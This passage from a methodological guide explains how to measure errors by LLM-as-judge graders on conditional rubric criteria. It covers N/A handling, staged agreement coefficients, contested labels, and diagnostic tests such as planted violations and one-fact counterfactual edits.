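Counting N/A as "met" hides 20 of the 60 applicability errors, and counting it as "not met" hides 40. In both cases, the remaining errors look like fulfillment errors. Dropping every pair that contains an N/A hides all 60, so a grader that judged every trigger correctly could receive the same 85%.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, surveyed 24 papers on language-model graders and found that the papers almost never presented their handling of ties, refusals and "cannot assess" verdicts as a deliberate choice. In an example with 100 judgments, dropping "cannot assess" verdicts gives an accuracy of 71.4%, counting them as "unmet" gives 70.0%, and keeping them as a third verdict gives 60.0%. Rao and Callison-Burch argue that these figures measure different things. Dropping the verdicts measures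 performance only where both the human and the grader gave a definite answer, which matches overall performance only under strong assumptions about why either one abstained.

Their analysis treats an abstention as a missing verdict, the one the human or grader would have given if forced to choose. This makes sense for "cannot assess", since the reply either mentioned a parent or did not, even if the log cuts off the relevant part. With N/A, no fulfillment verdict is missing, so a researcher can correctly leave true N/A cases out of a fulfillment score, provided they report applicability errors separately.

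A single score also hides the direction of the errors. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that accuracy and kappa on a yes-or-no question stay the same if the numbers of false positives and false negatives are swapped. On the 400 balanced cases, a grader with 30 over-applications and no under-applications would have the same accuracy and kappa for applicability as one with the counts reversed, but only the first would reward needless behavior. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing the full table of verdicts, the number of abstentions and the method of averaging across criteria, since pooling all verdicts gives more weight to criteria that apply often.

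#### How Autorubric counts a missing verdict

Rao and Callison-Burch's grading framework, Autorubric, shows how applicability errors can affect a score without affecting the published accuracy. They tested it on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. One criterion, the specificity of the advice, had an N/A option for questions that don't call for a concrete recommendation, such as requests for a definition.

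The reference label was N/A for 9 conversations. Gemini 3 Flash marked 6 of them N/A and wrongly marked another 10 conversations N/A. Its over-application rate was 3 out of 9, or 33% (95% interval 12% to 65%), and its under-application rate was 10 out of 91, or 11% (6% to 19%). The accuracy reported for this criterion, 39.5%, covers only the 81 conversations that neither the reference nor the model marked N/A, so it excludes all 13 applicability errors. Readers can calculate the error rates only because Rao and Callison-Burch also published the N/A counts.

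The 13 errors affect the conversations' scores. By default, Autorubric skips a criterion that the grader marks N/A or "cannot assess". Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted requirements and a response passes three of the other four.

| Treatment of the fifth criterion | Score |
|---|---|
| Skip it (default) | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Give half credit | 3.5/5 = 0.70 |
| Give zero or treat it as failed | 3/5 = 0.60 |

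Under the default, a wrong N/A on the fifth criterion raises the response's score from 0.60 to 0.75 if the response violated the criterion, and lowers it from 0.80 to 0.75 if the response met it. If the grader marks every criterion N/A, Autorubric gives the response 0, the lowest possible score, even when none of the criteria apply.

### Agreement coefficients for staged decisions

Researchers who analyze texts have a similar two-step task, because they first mark the relevant passages and then classify them. Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, provides a separate coefficient for each step. Both have the form

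α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The coefficient binary alpha measures, over the whole text, whether the coders marked the same parts as relevant. A second coefficient, cu-alpha, measures whether they classified the text the same way where their relevant passages overlap. In Krippendorff's example with two coders, binary alpha is 0.337 and cu-alpha is 0.459 for unordered categories. Cu-alpha covers only 60 of the 152 units of length, or 39% (the chapter prints 29%, apparently by mistake).

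For conditional criteria, the equivalent is one coefficient for "applies" against "does not apply" over all cases, and another for "met" against "violated" over the cases where both sides say the criterion applies. Each pair of a response and a criterion is already a defined unit, so an ordinary kappa or alpha is enough. Software for marking passages can give misleading results here. *Methods For Testing ICA*, the manual for the text-analysis program ATLAS.ti, warns that the program's overall binary alpha is always 1 when the segments are defined in advance, because every coder has then coded the same segments.

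In the balanced example, kappa is 0.70 for both applicability and fulfillment. After reweighting to natural conditions, it falls to 0.32 for applicability and 0.64 for fulfillment, mostly because rare triggers lower kappa. Staged coefficients measure agreement on the two questions separately, but they don't replace the four error rates. The fulfillment coefficient excludes cases where the two sides disagree about the trigger, so the researcher should report how many cases it covers.

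*Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units* (Krippendorff, 2006) recommends estimating confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the data with replacement and recalculating the coefficient each time. Rao and Callison-Burch advise drawing whole items rather than individual verdicts, since one mistake can affect several criteria for the same response.

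### Contested triggers

The rates above assume that each case has one correct applicability label. Reasonable people may disagree about the label for the user with tenth-grade homework, and a majority vote would hide that disagreement.

One solution is to give raters an option for cases where either answer is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, simulated the effect of such an option on how well researchers choose between graders. One rating per case with the option worked as well as three ratings per case without it.

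Their study of toxic comments shows that the treatment of disputed labels can change which grader is best. The original raters had to choose one answer, so the researchers had to assume how many of those who had not chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it. When they assumed 30%, comparing majority labels favored Claude Sonnet 3.5, but its decisions to allow or suppress a comment matched the raters' in 55% of cases, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. When they assumed that none would have accepted "toxic", Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the better choice, matching in 61% of cases compared with 6% for Mistral Small.

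A researcher can avoid that guess by keeping every rater's answer. Let hᵢ be the share of raters who say that the criterion applies to case i, and let gᵢ be 1 if the grader treats it as binding and 0 otherwise. The error rates then become

o = Σ(1 − hᵢ)gᵢ / Σ(1 − hᵢ)

u = Σhᵢ(1 − gᵢ) / Σhᵢ

When all raters agree, these formulas give the same results as before. Suppose the researcher adds 60 contested cases to the 400. Three of five raters say "applies" in 30 of them, and two of five say so in the other 30. The grader treats the criterion as binding in 21 cases from the first group and 12 from the second.

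| Cases and labels | Over-application | Under-application |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontested cases only | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| All cases, majority label | 18.3% | 17.0% |
| All cases, spread of labels | 19.8% | 18.5% |

A grader that always followed the majority would still have error rates of 5.2% in the last row, because some raters disagree with any verdict on a contested case. Reporting all three rows shows how much of the measured error depends on disputed labels. If the rates rise sharply when contested cases are included, rewriting the trigger may help more than replacing the grader.

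### Tracing the cause of an error

The four rates show how often each error occurs, but not why. Small changes to the test can narrow down the cause.

The researcher can tell the grader that the criterion applies and have it judge the applicable cases again. Any remaining errors are fulfillment errors. This also produces fulfillment verdicts on the cases that the grader had marked N/A. In the worked example, the grader had skipped 20 of the 100 violations. If it now passes 9 of those 20 and its other verdicts stay the same, the false-pass rate is 25% over all 100 violations, compared with 20% over the 80 it judged the first time. The original rate was too low because the skipped cases were harder.

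A weaker hint, which states a relevant fact but not whether the criterion applies, helps identify the cause of an applicability error. If adding "the user is 15" corrects the verdict, the grader probably missed the user's age. If only "the criterion applies" corrects it, the grader had identified the age but failed to apply the condition to it. A grader that still returns "violated" when the prompt states that the criterion does *not* apply isn't using the N/A verdict correctly.

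**Planting violations.** Violations can be too rare to estimate the false-pass rate, but a researcher can create more by rewriting good replies to break the criterion. A grader that answers "met" for such a reply has made a fulfillment error, and one that answers "N/A" has made an applicability error. Yang and colleagues required each planted change to be visible in the text and incompatible with the original rule. For example, replacing "provide at most 3 options" with "provide only 2 options" plants no violation, because two options still satisfy the original. They also kept only violations that a model had missed. This would inflate an estimated error rate, so a researcher measuring the rate should keep every valid violation.

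A researcher can test whether a criterion's condition causes errors by deleting it. On applicable cases, shortening the criterion to "the reply must suggest involving a parent" doesn't change the correct verdict, so if the model's wrong verdict becomes right, the condition probably caused the error. The researcher also needs a control missing from Qi and colleagues' test, a reworded criterion that keeps the condition. On N/A cases, deleting the condition makes the criterion apply, so the old labels are no longer valid.

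**Comparing equivalent wordings.** If the grader switches between N/A and a definite verdict when a criterion using "if" is reworded as an equivalent one using "unless", at least one verdict contains an applicability error. On an applicable case, a switch between "met" and "violated" points to a fulfillment error. Some switches will happen by chance, so the researcher needs a baseline from repeated identical requests. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* obtains one by grading each case five times and averaging the agreement between all ten pairs of verdicts. It also compares conservative, neutral and permissive grading instructions, but these differ in meaning, so a changed verdict may be a reasonable response to a borderline case.

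**Changing one user fact.** The most direct test varies the user's age and the reply separately. This gives four versions of each conversation, and the correct answers for each version are known.

| User's message | Reply suggests a parent | Reply does not |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm 15" | Met | Violated |
| "I'm 34" | N/A | N/A |

Within each column only the age changes, so a grader that reads the trigger correctly must switch between N/A and a definite verdict. In the top row only the reply changes, so a grader that answers "met" both times has made a false pass. If the verdict in the bottom row changes with the reply, the reply is influencing the grader's judgment of whether the criterion applies.
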